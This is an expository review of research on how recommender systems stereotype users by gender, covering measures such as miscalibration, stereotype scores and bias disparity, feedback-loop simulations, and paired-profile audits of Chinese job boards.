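The real data came from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. The model was trained on nine million ratings from about 70,000 users, and the analysis covered the 400 most popular films, which make 79,800 possible pairs. Only 8.1% of those pairs ever appeared as a user's top two, although 89% of the films could appear individually. The most similar films appeared together almost 100 times as often as the least similar.

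Few people would want some of the missing pairs, such as a slasher film and a cartoon for toddlers, in the same list. In a simulation with randomly drawn tastes, a perfect recommender would have shown 53.5% of the pairs, while the trained model showed 35.7%. The 8.1% for MovieLens can't be compared with a perfect recommender in the same way, because nobody knows those users' true tastes. Longer lists would also show more pairs.

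Longer vectors leave more room for unusual combinations. In the simulation with random tastes, vectors of 64 numbers made most pairs possible in principle, but standard training still did not give users the vectors they needed. Even with 128 numbers, the range of pairs that users got did not improve, although the model predicted ratings better. A team that lengthens the vectors and monitors only prediction error could therefore believe it was fixing the problem.

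### Several vectors for one person

Guo and colleagues propose giving each user $m$ vectors and scoring every item by whichever of them suits it best:

$$s(j) = \max_{i = 1, \dots, m} u_i^{\top} v_j$$

Suppose Nadia has one vector for football, (1, 0), and another for make-up, (−1, 0). The highlights score 1.2, the make-up tutorial 1.0, the lecture 0.8 and the food tour 0.4, so she now gets the two videos she wants. The make-up tutorial's poor match with her football vector no longer lowers its score.

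They proved that if a user has at least as many vectors as there are places in the list ($m \ge K$), and every item is accessible on its own, then every set of $K$ items is jointly accessible. In the proof, the user has one vector for each wanted item, chosen to rank that item first. The vectors are scaled so that all the wanted items have equal scores and no other item can score higher.

The guarantee applies only when every item is accessible on its own. A fifth video with the vector (0.5, 0.5) would lie inside the four-sided figure, so no vector would ever put it first. A list of 20 items also needs 20 vectors per user, and someone with ten ratings provides very little data for fitting them. The theorem shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that training will find them. Guo and colleagues trained only single-vector models in their experiments.

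### Pulled towards the average

The simulated minority got too much of what set it apart. Ahn and Lin study the opposite error, in which recommendations drift towards what the average user likes. They start from miscalibration, the mismatch between the mix of genres in a user's record, $p$, and the mix in the recommendations, $q$. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$MC_u = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p(c) \log \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

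If Nadia's record is half football and half make-up and the site recommends three make-up videos for every football video, her miscalibration is 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25), or 0.14. If football falls to 5% of the recommendations, it is 0.83. The measure rises steeply as a genre disappears, but it is the same whichever of the two genres is over-recommended, so three football videos for every make-up video would also give 0.14.

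For a whole system, Ahn and Lin split miscalibration into two parts, where $\bar P$ is the average record and $\bar Q$ the average set of recommendations:

$$MC(P,Q) = \underbrace{D_{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, \bar Q)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{E\big[D_{KL}(\bar Q \,\|\, Q)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is positive if, for example, the site as a whole recommends more action films than people watch. Variance measures how much recommendations differ between users. Calling both of them error is questionable, because a site that matched every user's record exactly would have no miscalibration but would still have positive variance, since its users differ. Variance is better understood here as the amount of personalisation, some of which is correct.

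Their stereotype measure for a whole system asks how much of the difference between users has been lost:

$$ST = 1 - \frac{E[D(q, \bar Q)]}{E[D(p, \bar P)]}$$

$D$ is a symmetric version of the KL divergence. A score of 0.47 means users' recommendations are 47% closer to the average recommendations than users' records are to the average record. Zero means no overall loss of differences between users, and a negative score means the software exaggerates those differences.

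Ahn and Lin tested five algorithms on a smaller MovieLens dataset with 5,180 users, 18 genres and recommendation lists of 20 films. UserKNN recommends what the most similar users liked, and ItemKNN recommends films whose fans overlap with those of films the user liked. BPR and WRMF fit vectors in different ways, and NeuMF is a neural network. The "after" columns in the table show results after applying a remedy described below.

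| Algorithm | Users with a positive stereotype score | System score, before / after | Miscalibration, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 93.5% | 0.471 / 0.467 | 2.79 / 2.81 |
| ItemKNN | 74.5% | 0.215 / 0.237 | 3.87 / 3.86 |
| BPR | 66.4% | 0.164 / 0.160 | 4.69 / 4.82 |
| WRMF | 55.9% | 0.071 / 0.102 | 4.79 / 4.76 |
| NeuMF | 44.2% | 0.116 / 0.062 | 4.42 / 5.37 |

The simpler algorithms stereotyped more, and UserKNN stereotyped the most. It blends the tastes of many people, which probably blurs what is unusual about each person. UserKNN also had the lowest miscalibration, so a platform that chose its algorithm by miscalibration alone would have picked it. Its miscalibration may be low because a blended list rarely omits a genre completely and so avoids the largest KL penalties.

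It is less clear whether simpler algorithms are also less biased. They are according to the abstract, but according to the results section, bias makes up a larger share of their miscalibration. These claims could both be true, because the simpler algorithms have less miscalibration overall (2.79 versus 4.42), so a larger share of it can still be a smaller amount of bias.

Women and older people, both minorities in this dataset, had higher miscalibration than men and younger people, averaged over the five algorithms. Women and older people were also more affected by bias. Older users had higher stereotype scores with every algorithm. Women had higher scores than men with some algorithms and lower scores with others, so the study does not show that recommenders stereotype women more than men. Its averages also cover all users, so the scores do not measure stereotyping by gender.

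People with unusual tastes had the highest stereotype scores, especially those who stuck to a few genres. The formula partly explains this, because its first term is the user's distance from the average. These users' recommendations were also more varied than their recorded tastes. For example, someone who watches only horror might keep getting popular comedies.

### Adding data for people the model serves badly

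If the software stereotypes people because the data includes too few users like them, giving their ratings more weight might help. Ahn and Lin tried this by repeating some of the stereotyped users' ratings, more often for some groups than for others, and retraining each algorithm.

Stereotyping fell with three of the five algorithms, and for two of those the change was tiny. With the third, NeuMF, the stereotyping score fell by almost half, but accuracy dropped and miscalibration rose from 4.42 to 5.37. In every case, stereotyping and miscalibration moved in opposite directions. These are the best results from several settings that the researchers tried, so someone else's first attempt might do worse.

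*A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System* (Baidya, Patra and Dash, 2026) presents a newer method for users who have few interactions or get poor recommendations. A second model predicts what else each of these users would like, and the method adds those predictions to the training data as if the user had chosen the items. It keeps a user's additions only if they improve that user's results or the results for users overall. On a MovieLens dataset, the method scored 0.146 on a standard accuracy measure for lists of ten, compared with 0.066 for the best of four earlier fairness methods.

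Baidya and colleagues measured only accuracy, which could improve without reducing stereotyping. The invented interactions come from a model trained on the same records, so if that model underrates football for someone like Nadia, the extra data will contain more make-up.

### Bias disparity

A simpler measure, which Ahn and Lin also use, looks at one category of items and one group of users at a time. If $p(c,G)$ is the share of category $c$ in group $G$'s records and $q(c,G)$ is its share in the group's recommendations, the bias disparity is:

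$$BD(c,G) = \frac{q(c,G) - p(c,G)}{p(c,G)}$$

If action films make up 60% of men's records and 75% of what the software recommends to them, the bias disparity is (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.60, or 0.25. The baseline is always the group's own past records, so a negative value means that the category's share of recommendations is smaller than its share of those records. Ahn and Lin's paper gives the formula as $1 - q/p$, where $p$ is the share in the records and $q$ is the share in the recommendations. That formula has the opposite sign, but the paper's text treats positive values as amplification, which fits only the formula used here.

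Because bias disparity is a ratio, a small change in a small category can produce a large value. A rise from 2% to 3% gives 0.5, twice the value for the action films. Equal values for two groups can also hide a growing gap. If action's share rises from 60% to 66% for men and from 20% to 22% for women, both groups have a bias disparity of 0.1, but the difference between them grows from 40 to 44 percentage points.

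In Ahn and Lin's data, action, thriller and other genres that they classed as favourites of the male majority tended to gain share in recommendations. The simpler algorithms increased that share more, especially for the minority groups. This means women are shown more of what men watch, a distortion opposite to assuming that a woman wants romantic comedies.

### Women who write and women who sing

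Other researchers have studied the gender of the people who make the items. Their work concerns which creators get recommended, which would involve stereotyping users only if, for example, the software recommended books by women to a woman because other women read them.

Ekstrand and Kluver (2021), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, used records from Amazon and the reader communities BookCrossing and Goodreads. They found that common algorithms tend to pass on at least some of each reader's leaning towards male or female authors to their recommendations, some much more strongly than others. Their 2019 preprint gives the average share of female authors in 1,000 readers' records and in the 50 books recommended to each reader. The bias disparity can be calculated from these shares. The figures below are for models that ignore star ratings and count any interaction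 with a book as interest.

| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of authors in records | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Bias disparity, item-based neighbours | −0.07 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Bias disparity, user-based neighbours | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Bias disparity, matrix factorization (ALS) | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Bias disparity, BPR | −0.03 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

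The models did not consistently favour male authors. The item-based method reduced female authors' share on Amazon but raised it on the other two sites. Results were less favourable to women when the models used star ratings. On Goodreads, the user-based method reduced women's share from 45.3% to 36.4%, a bias disparity of −0.20. The shares cover only books whose author's gender appears in library records, about a third of the Goodreads titles.

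An average near zero can also hide changes for individual readers. Suppose women wrote 80% of one reader's books and 20% of another's, and an algorithm halves each reader's leaning on the log-odds scale that Ekstrand and Kluver use. Odds of four to one become two to one, so women wrote 67% of the first reader's recommendations and 33% of the second's. The average stays at 50% and the bias disparity for the pair is zero, but both readers' recommendations are closer to an even split than their own books. Ahn and Lin's stereotype score detects this effect.

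The results for music are similar. For *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) trained a matrix factorization model on listening histories from Last.fm, a site that logs what people play. Women made up 25.26% of solo artists in the histories and 25.44% in the recommendations, a bias disparity of 0.01. Their share of individual tracks rose from 25.33% in the histories to 28.99% in the recommendations, a bias disparity of 0.14.

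Women's position in the lists looks much worse. Counting the top place as zero, the first woman appeared at position 6.8 on average and the first man at 0.6. Some of this gap arises because there are fewer women, since the averages were 3.3 and 0.3 even in randomly ordered lists. The rest could arise because the software ranks women below men within a given list, or because some listeners got nearly all men and others nearly all women. The second explanation would make both the first woman and the first man appear later than in the random lists, as they did. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing positions within lists that have the same number of women.

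Recommending the same most-played tracks to everyone raised women's share of recommendations more than personalisation did. Two-thirds of those tracks were by women. However, only 5% of the top recommendations matched a track in the hidden part of a listener's history, compared with 47% for the personalised model.

Both teams also tried changing the lists themselves. Ekstrand and Kluver skipped any book that would worsen a list's gender balance. In the models that ignore star ratings, recommending equal numbers of books by men and women reduced accuracy by between 2% and 8%, while matching each reader's own past balance reduced it by at most about 4%. Ferraro and colleagues interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men, who agreed that platforms should promote women's music more. The researchers then moved every male artist down seven places, which reduced accuracy by about 5% on average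 over rounds of simulated retraining. In the related simulations in *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer found that such re-ranking affected gender balance over time more than their assumptions about how listeners choose did.

### When personalisation reduces a category

In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that personalised feeds push disturbing material. They studied content warnings, such as those for gore or sexual content, rather than stereotypes. They combined MovieLens ratings with votes from Does the Dog Die?, a site where volunteers flag upsetting scenes, and collected 46 million likes from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. Their measure, which has the same form as bias disparity, is a warning's share of the top 100 recommendations divided by its share of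 the user's history, minus one.

On both sites, the personalised model recommended less content with warnings than users' histories contained, and less than either of the simple alternatives. Relative to users' histories, the most popular titles carried the most warnings for films, while random choices carried the most for fan fiction.

The average exaggerates the reduction. When a user's history has no item with some warning, Kovacs and colleagues add an imaginary one to avoid dividing by zero. If the recommendations have none either, the measure shows a fall of 100% although nothing changed. With 137 film warnings, most of them rare, this must happen often. The comparison is more convincing for common warnings such as gore, where the personalised model was again lowest. But only about 0.2% of its top ten films were among the favourites the researchers had held back for testing, so a more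 accurate recommender might behave differently.

### What replayed records leave out

Such studies usually measure accuracy by hiding part of each user's record, training on the rest and counting a recommendation as correct if it appears in the hidden part. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of attempts to match recommendations to users' tastes, notes that this offline test remains the most common in the field because it is quick and easy to reproduce.

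Suppose Nadia would love a documentary about women's football that no feed has ever shown her. It cannot be in the part of her record hidden for testing, so recommending it lowers a model's accuracy score, while recommending another make-up tutorial may raise it. These tests favour models that repeat past behaviour, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. MovieLens ratings, for instance, come from people who were already using a recommender. Pooling more people's clicks does not solve this if similar feeds influenced them all. An estimate that gender balance lowers accuracy by 5% therefore measures how much less a list resembles past behaviour, and people might like the new list more or less than that suggests.

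A replay also can't show what people would do with the list. If a site raises action films from 60% to 75% of a man's recommendations, he may watch more of them, skip the extra ones or cancel his subscription. He may also not notice the change. In one user study that *Calibrated Recommendations* describes, participants reported seeing improvements in fairness only when the system told them about the change. In another, people generally noticed differences in how much algorithms favoured popular items.

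## Feedback loops that preserve or enlarge group differences

Platforms train each new recommendation model on how people responded to earlier recommendations. A small difference between two groups can then grow, persist or fade, even if the software applies the same rule to everyone. Researchers have mostly studied this with equations and simulated users, because few outsiders can experiment on a live recommender for long.

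### Ten rounds on an invented site

Suppose a site offers only make-up and football videos. Each woman clicks 11% of the make-up videos she sees and 9% of the football videos, the rates are reversed for each man, and nobody's taste changes. In the first round, everyone sees equal numbers of both, so make-up gets 55% of women's clicks and 45% of men's.

In every later round, the site builds a new feed from the viewer's last clicks and records what the viewer clicks next. It doesn't need data on anyone's gender. Under one rule, the new feed copies the mix of topics in the viewer's last clicks. Under another, the site divides the clicks on each topic by the number of videos shown on that topic, then sets the mix in proportion to those click rates. The table gives make-up's share of clicks.

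| Round | Copying clicks: women / men | Gap (points) | Using click rates: women / men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% / 45.0% | 10.0 | 55.0% / 45.0% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 59.9% / 40.1% | 19.8 | 59.9% / 40.1% | 19.8 |
| 3 | 64.6% / 35.4% | 29.2 | 59.9% / 40.1% | 19.8 |
| 4 | 69.1% / 30.9% | 38.1 | 59.9% / 40.1% | 19.8 |
| 5 | 73.2% / 26.8% | 46.3 | 59.9% / 40.1% | 19.8 |
| 10 | 88.1% / 11.9% | 76.3 | 59.9% / 40.1% | 19.8 |

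Copying clicks counts the same preference again in every round. Women see more make-up because they clicked it more last time, and they still click a higher proportion of the make-up they see. If $a_t$ is make-up's share of women's clicks in round $t$, then:

$$\frac{a_{t+1}}{1-a_{t+1}} = \frac{11}{9} \times \frac{a_t}{1-a_t}$$

Under the second rule, women's click rates are always 11% and 9%, so their feed stays at 55% make-up and the gap stops growing after round two. If everyone kept the even feed, the gap would stay at 10 points.

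### Reproduced, amplified or stabilised

A loop reproduces a group difference if the gap persists, as it does with the even feed. It amplifies the difference if the gap grows beyond a stated baseline, here the 10 points under that feed. It stabilises a category if individuals can no longer move away from it, whatever happens to the average gap.

Suppose Nadia loses interest in make-up after nine rounds of copying and starts clicking as the men do. Her next feed is 86% make-up, so 83% of her clicks still go to make-up, and she needs nine rounds to get back to an even split. If the site also dropped any category that got less than 15% of a viewer's clicks, football would have disappeared from her feed after round nine, and she could not bring it back because she would have no football items to click.

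Something similar can happen with real algorithms. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) simulated repeated recommendations to MovieLens users and found that once a user's recommendations had narrowed, they were hard to broaden by changing only that user's ratings. Other people's ratings help determine which items the software treats as similar, so one person has little effect on those similarities.

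Algorithms also differ in their effects on the first pass, before any retraining. In the data for *Crank up the volume* (2019), users preferred action to romance by 67.5% to 32.5%. Recommenders based on similar users or items increased that skew, two matrix factorization models reduced it, and a third left it about the same. These results come from a single pass, so they don't show whether retraining would compound them.

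### More alike, but no better served

In simulations published in 2018, Chaney and colleagues kept users' tastes fixed and varied how often the software learned from choices its recommendations had influenced. They simulated 100 users and added ten new items every round. Each user chose one item per round, without repeats, based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high it ranked in the list.

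The team compared six recommenders. Four were based on popularity, item descriptions, friends' choices and matrix factorization, respectively. The fifth ordered items at random, and the sixth, an "ideal" recommender, ranked them by how much each user would actually enjoy them. In one setup, the software trained once, after 50 rounds without personalisation, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

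Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the person the software rated most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users with ten items each and four in common score 4/16, or 0.25. They then compared these scores with the same users' scores under the ideal list.

When the recommender was trained only once, paired users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. With constant retraining, every recommender except the random one made them more alike than the ideal list did. Their similarity kept rising without a matching gain in enjoyment, and the users who had become most like their partners tended to enjoy their items less. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most of all with the popularity list.

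The simulation had no men or women, so it did not measure stereotyping. If all users become more alike, the gap between two groups may shrink. But if the software mostly pairs women with women, each group could become more uniform, leaving less room for tastes like Nadia's.

The result depends heavily on how users are paired. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation in *Simulation as Experiment*, they first paired users by their true tastes, which never change. With this pairing, recommendations based on matrix factorization or item descriptions made users *less* alike than the ideal list did. The two versions differed by one line of code among hundreds. Both measures are reasonable, but the original pairs users whom the software already rates as similar, perhaps because they have clicked the same things, and this may account for some of the measured similarity.

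### When tastes follow the feed

Chaney's users could be steered, but their preferences could not change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled preference change directly. In their simplest version, a person's interest $\mu$ in an item changes each time the site shows it:

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

Here $k$ is how strongly existing interest reinforces itself, and $b$ is a constant push. If $k$ is above zero, interest moves away from the balance point $-b/k$ without limit, unless it starts there. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at that point. If $k$ is below −2, interest swings back and forth ever more widely.

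Suppose women's interest in make-up starts at 55 on some scale and men's at 45. Both groups have the same $k$ and $b$ and keep seeing the videos. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes $b$, so the gap after $t$ rounds is $10(1+k)^t$. With $k = 0.2$, the gap grows from 10 to 12, 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 over four rounds. It shrinks to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 if $k = -0.2$, perhaps because people tire of what they see often. Whether the gap grows therefore depends only on the sign of $k$, which describes the viewers.

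The recommender affects how quickly this happens, because it determines how often people see each item. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time, and whose interest changed after each click or refusal. With every recommender except a random one, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Steadily adding new items and continuing to show some items at random slowed or stopped this narrowing.

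This model treats items as unrelated, so liking one make-up video has no bearing on the next. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that this leaves out the essence of collaborative filtering. In their model, matrix factorization gives each item a score $s$, which a standard curve $\sigma$ converts into a predicted probability that the user will like it. The true probability differs from the prediction by a drift:

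$$\pi_t(x) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2}$$

The user's sensitivity, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ keeps the result between 0% and 100%. If the software predicts that a woman has a 55% chance of liking a make-up video and $\gamma$ is 0.5, her true chance is about 65%. For a man with a prediction of 45%, it is about 35%. She likes more videos than the software expected and he likes fewer, so it raises her score and lowers his. On average, the user's vector $u$ changes like this:

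$$u_{t+1} = \Big(I + \sum_x c_{t,x}\, x x^{\top}\Big)\, u_t, \qquad c_{t,x} > 0$$

Each $x$ is an item's vector, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that if the items vary in every dimension and $u$ does not start at zero, $u$ grows longer in every round, so it never settles. If the item features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero without changing sign. In their simulations, predictions above 50% moved towards 100% and predictions below 50% moved towards 0%. The 55% and 45% viewers would therefore move apart. But viewers who started at 60% and 55% would both approach 100%, and the gap between them would eventually close.

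The runaway growth follows almost directly from how the model defines drift. Whenever the software predicts more than 50%, the user's true liking is higher than the prediction, no matter how much the software has already raised its estimate. The model therefore excludes a viewer who comes to like make-up a little more and then stops changing.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment at Facebook on people who often saw videos with borderline nudity. The site cut these videos' scores to a tenth for about 37,000 of them. This group saw fewer such videos than a control group of the same size and interacted with content up to 2% more. The experiment did not measure stereotypes. It also did not test the drift equation, because lowering the scores would reduce exposure even if tastes never changed.

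### Women's records drift towards men's

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues measured a gender gap using a million MovieLens ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, simulated users' picks from its lists, estimated how the users would rate those picks, and added the ratings to the users' profiles. They ran this simulation with UserKNN, BPR and a list of the most popular films.

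With all three, the difference between men's and women's mixes of genres shrank sharply. Men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings, so the recommendations favoured films that men had rated. Women's profiles moved towards the starting average for all users, and moved further from their own starting mix than men's profiles did from theirs. The "amplification" in the title refers to the rise in the average popularity of the recommended films over time, not to the gender gap.

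The simulated users chose films by their position in the list and never rejected one for its genre, so the women's profiles were almost bound to follow the recommendations. Mansoury and colleagues say that the profiles changed, not the women's underlying tastes. A real woman might skip the extra action films, and the software could learn from her refusals.

Music simulations also suggest that this kind of drift affects minorities more. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) found that most of the models they tested reduced the share of local artists in recommendations. The long-run effect was strongest for listeners from less represented countries, such as Finland.

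Feedback loops can also change who uses a site. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes a simulated platform that began with 496 users in one group and 504 in another. Each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger, and the platform settled at a lopsided mix. The groups were almost equal in size at the start, so the loop itself produced the imbalance.

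### What the 2025 and 2026 models changed

Newer simulations come closer to how platforms operate. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from real Amazon purchases and periodically retrained the recommender. Their simulated shoppers bought some recommended items and chose others on their own. They concluded that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer products.

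*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) revises the first half of that conclusion, adding listening data from Last.fm and following users month by month for two years. At the end of a run, people who relied more on recommendations usually had more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. Within each run, though, individual variety fell over time. This happened at every level of reliance tested, including zero, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. Another likely cause is the assumed shopping habits, because 40% of the items users considered when choosing for themselves were their own past favourites.

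The increase in similarity also depended on the domain. With three of the eight algorithms, similarity between Amazon users more than doubled between no reliance and full reliance, while the largest increase on Last.fm was about 15%. The Amazon data include shoppers' gender, age and race, but the study did not measure gaps between such groups, so it cannot show whether stereotyping grew.

Other recent models make different assumptions about how people respond. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds friends who influence one another, creators who adapt to their audiences, and some "stubbornness", a constant pull back to each person's first opinion. Each new opinion is a weighted average of existing ones, so no opinion can grow without limit as it can in Jiang's equation. Opinions can still form clusters when the software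 is designed only to please each user.

In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) studied software designed as if users' tastes were fixed, even though its recommendations change them. They found that it can polarise users if it relies heavily on what has worked before and explores little. Both models concern opinions or preferences in general. A simulation accompanying *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) deals with gender. In it, groups with no initial difference in political interests drifted apart, but the software gave extra weight to similarity between accounts with the same gendered viewing pattern.

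### People who react to being classified

In all these models, people respond to items or to one another. The philosopher Ian Hacking described how people, unlike quarks, also respond to being classified, and called this the looping effect. One of his examples was multiple personality disorder. Once doctors had described the condition, patients began to show symptoms that fitted the description, and doctors then revised the description to fit the patients.

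Suppose Nadia's site puts the heading "For beauty lovers like you" above a row of videos. She might start to think of herself as a beauty lover and watch more, or find the label insulting and watch less. Jiang's equation would include either reaction in $k$, even though the heading caused it rather than the videos. An experiment could separate the heading's effect from that of the videos by showing everyone the same videos, randomly giving some people a neutral heading, and later comparing how people describe themselves and what they choose from a common feed. Interviews can help show whether people notice such labels. Users never see most of a recommender's categories, which are unnamed directions in a vector space.

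In *A New Algorithmic Identity* (2011), the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold argued that "male" and "female" online are often statistical categories that companies infer from browsing, and that their meaning shifts as the data change. Simulations such as Mansoury's keep the same men and women in each group throughout. But if a site infers gender from clicks, it may relabel a man who watches make-up videos as a woman. The gap between the site's two categories could then grow while the gap between actual men and women stayed the same. Testing this would require recording the site's labels repeatedly and asking the same people about their gender.

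The sociologist Massimo Airoldi is more concerned with where the initial 55/45 difference comes from. *Machine Habitus* (2022) borrows Pierre Bourdieu's term "habitus" for the lasting tastes and habits people acquire from their place in society. Airoldi argues that software acquires something comparable from the records people leave, then passes it back to them through its recommendations. This adds class, family and schooling to the models, in which researchers simply choose the size of the starting gap. It also suggests that the same feed may affect people from different backgrounds differently. To test that, researchers would need to randomly vary the recommendations shown to people from each background and follow them long enough to see whether the effects differ.

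### The assumed user decides a great deal

The main objection to simulations of feedback loops is that their results depend on how researchers assume people behave. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) shows this for political topics rather than stereotypes. Simulated users who follow recommendations blindly end up with niche, extreme content. When they instead choose items by how much they value them, most skip that content, and the software can come to recommend less of it.

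Winecoff and colleagues add that simulations often use the same name for different measures. "Homogenization" can mean that one person's choices narrow over time, that two people choose the same items, or, in Mansoury's work, that men's and women's genre mixes converge. In one simulation they discuss, recommendations kept each person's choices from narrowing but made different people's choices more alike. Two studies can therefore seem to contradict each other when they have only measured different things.

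Modellers reply that simplification helps them isolate a cause. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) points out that real platforms differ in too many ways at once, whereas researchers can change one feature of a simulation and test it under both plausible and extreme assumptions. Winecoff and colleagues, despite their criticisms, defend Thomas Schelling's famous model of segregated neighbourhoods on similar grounds. The model does not look much like a real city, but it shows that a single preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregation. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), Dean, Dong and colleagues argue that writing down how users change also makes the assumptions explicit. They note that conventional recommenders make an assumption too, usually that tastes are fixed.

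This is a good defence of claims about what can happen. The invented site shows that a gap can grow from 10 points to 76 with no change in anyone's taste, and no survey of real viewers could overturn that. It doesn't show how often this happens. Dean and colleagues found that researchers had used such models mostly to anticipate or control effects, and much less to monitor real systems. For make-up videos, the unknown is $k$, which a platform could estimate by assigning feeds at random and later giving everyone the same feed.

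## Audits of job recommendations, job advertising and chatbot suggestions

Outsiders can rarely randomise what a platform recommends, but they can register two accounts that differ only in whether the user is listed as a man or a woman. Any systematic difference in the recommendations the accounts receive then comes from the stated gender. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending matching CVs under different names and counting the replies.

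The design removes selection, because a fictitious user has no tastes. It also gets around the problem that nobody can observe the same person under two conditions, since a researcher can submit the same profile twice. If $Y(x,g)$ is some feature of the jobs recommended to a profile with content $x$ and stated gender $g$, such as their average pay, the effect of gender is:

$$E_x\big[\,Y(x,\text{female}) - Y(x,\text{male})\,\big]$$

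Job boards suit this kind of audit well because a new profile has a gender field and no history, so researchers can change the stated gender and nothing else. On platforms where they can signal gender only through the videos an account watches, changing the gender signal also changes the account's behaviour.

### Matched job seekers on four Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, audited China's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. The boards require every new user to choose "male" or "female". On each board, they picked 35 narrow job types, some mostly female, some mostly male and some mixed, at junior and senior levels. For each type, they created pairs of profiles with the same education, experience, current wage and desired job. The profiles in a pair differed only in the stated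 gender and the gender of the first name. Using two ages and four cities, they created 2,240 profiles in total.

The profiles then went through the same steps over eight weeks:

| Stage | What each pair did | New information for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | Published both profiles and saved the recommendations at once | The profile itself |
| Start of round 1, two weeks later | Logged in and saved the top ten jobs | Recruiters' reactions to the profile |
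| End of round 1 | Applied to those ten jobs, refreshed the page and saved the new top ten | The profile's own applications |
| Rounds 2 and 3, two weeks apart | Repeated round 1 | More reactions and applications |
| Round 4 | Counted recruiters' views a last time | |

Each profile applied to 30 jobs, ten at a time from the top of its list, so men and women could not differ in how they chose.

On average, 87.6% of the jobs recommended to a profile were also recommended to an otherwise identical profile of the other gender. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less, required 0.9% less experience and were 1% less likely to be at firms with more than 1,000 employees than jobs recommended to men. These gaps are small but too consistent to be due to chance.

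Gender does not account for all of the other 12.4% of jobs. Job boards often spread good matches across users so that one vacancy does not attract everybody, so two identical men would probably also get slightly different lists. But that variation is random with respect to gender, so it would not consistently send the better-paid jobs to men.

Zhang and Kuhn also measured the wording of the adverts. They reduced the text to 172 common words and phrases and scored each from 0 to 4 by how many of four sources classed it as female: published word lists, a survey of American workers, a survey of Chinese workers and ChatGPT. "Patient" and "assist" scored 4. An advert's score is the sum of its words' scores. Jobs recommended to women had 0.07 standard deviations more stereotypically female content than jobs recommended to men. The adverts women saw more often mentioned carefulness, flexible hours,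 maternity leave and the applicant's face or figure. Men saw more adverts that mentioned leadership, night work and working under pressure.

The abstract of an earlier version, Zhang and Kuhn's *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2024), gives a figure of 0.58 for female content, about eight times as large. It compares jobs that only the woman saw with jobs that only the man saw and leaves out everything they both saw. If $d$ is the share of each list that the twin did not get, and $s$, $f$ and $m$ are the average scores of shared, female-only and male-only jobs, the gap between whole lists is:

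$$[(1-d)s + d f] - [(1-d)s + d m] = d\,(f-m) = 0.124 \times 0.576 \approx 0.07$$

The two figures therefore describe the same data. A woman's first ten recommendations will include about one job that an otherwise identical man is not shown, and that job will tend to be noticeably more "female" than the one he sees instead.

The design probably understates how much the boards could steer people. Both members of each pair already worked in the same narrow occupation and asked to stay in it. The lists might differ much more for a pair undecided between software engineering and office administration, but the study included no such profiles.

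### Declared gender, recruiters and past applications

The gaps already existed in round 0, before the profiles had clicked on anything or recruiters had seen them. For experience, firm size and both kinds of stereotyped wording, they were 88% to 118% as large as the gaps over the whole experiment. The pay gap was 77% as large, though not statistically significant in round 0 alone. Since nothing else differed within a pair, the software must have used gender. It could have inferred gender from the name, but Zhang and Kuhn think this unlikely because the profile has a field for gender and Chinese law does not explicitly forbid using it.

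This is unequal treatment based on a stated attribute. It is also stereotyping, because the boards treated the women as more typical of their gender than their profiles supported. No profile expressed a wish for flexible hours or a talent for patience. Rich's program Grundy did much the same with the name John.

Behaviour may still have affected the recommendations in round 0. A job board could have trained its matching software on years of applications by other women, or on recruiters' past decisions about which women to call back. Zhang and Kuhn count this as matching on content, because the software had no information about the new user except the profile.

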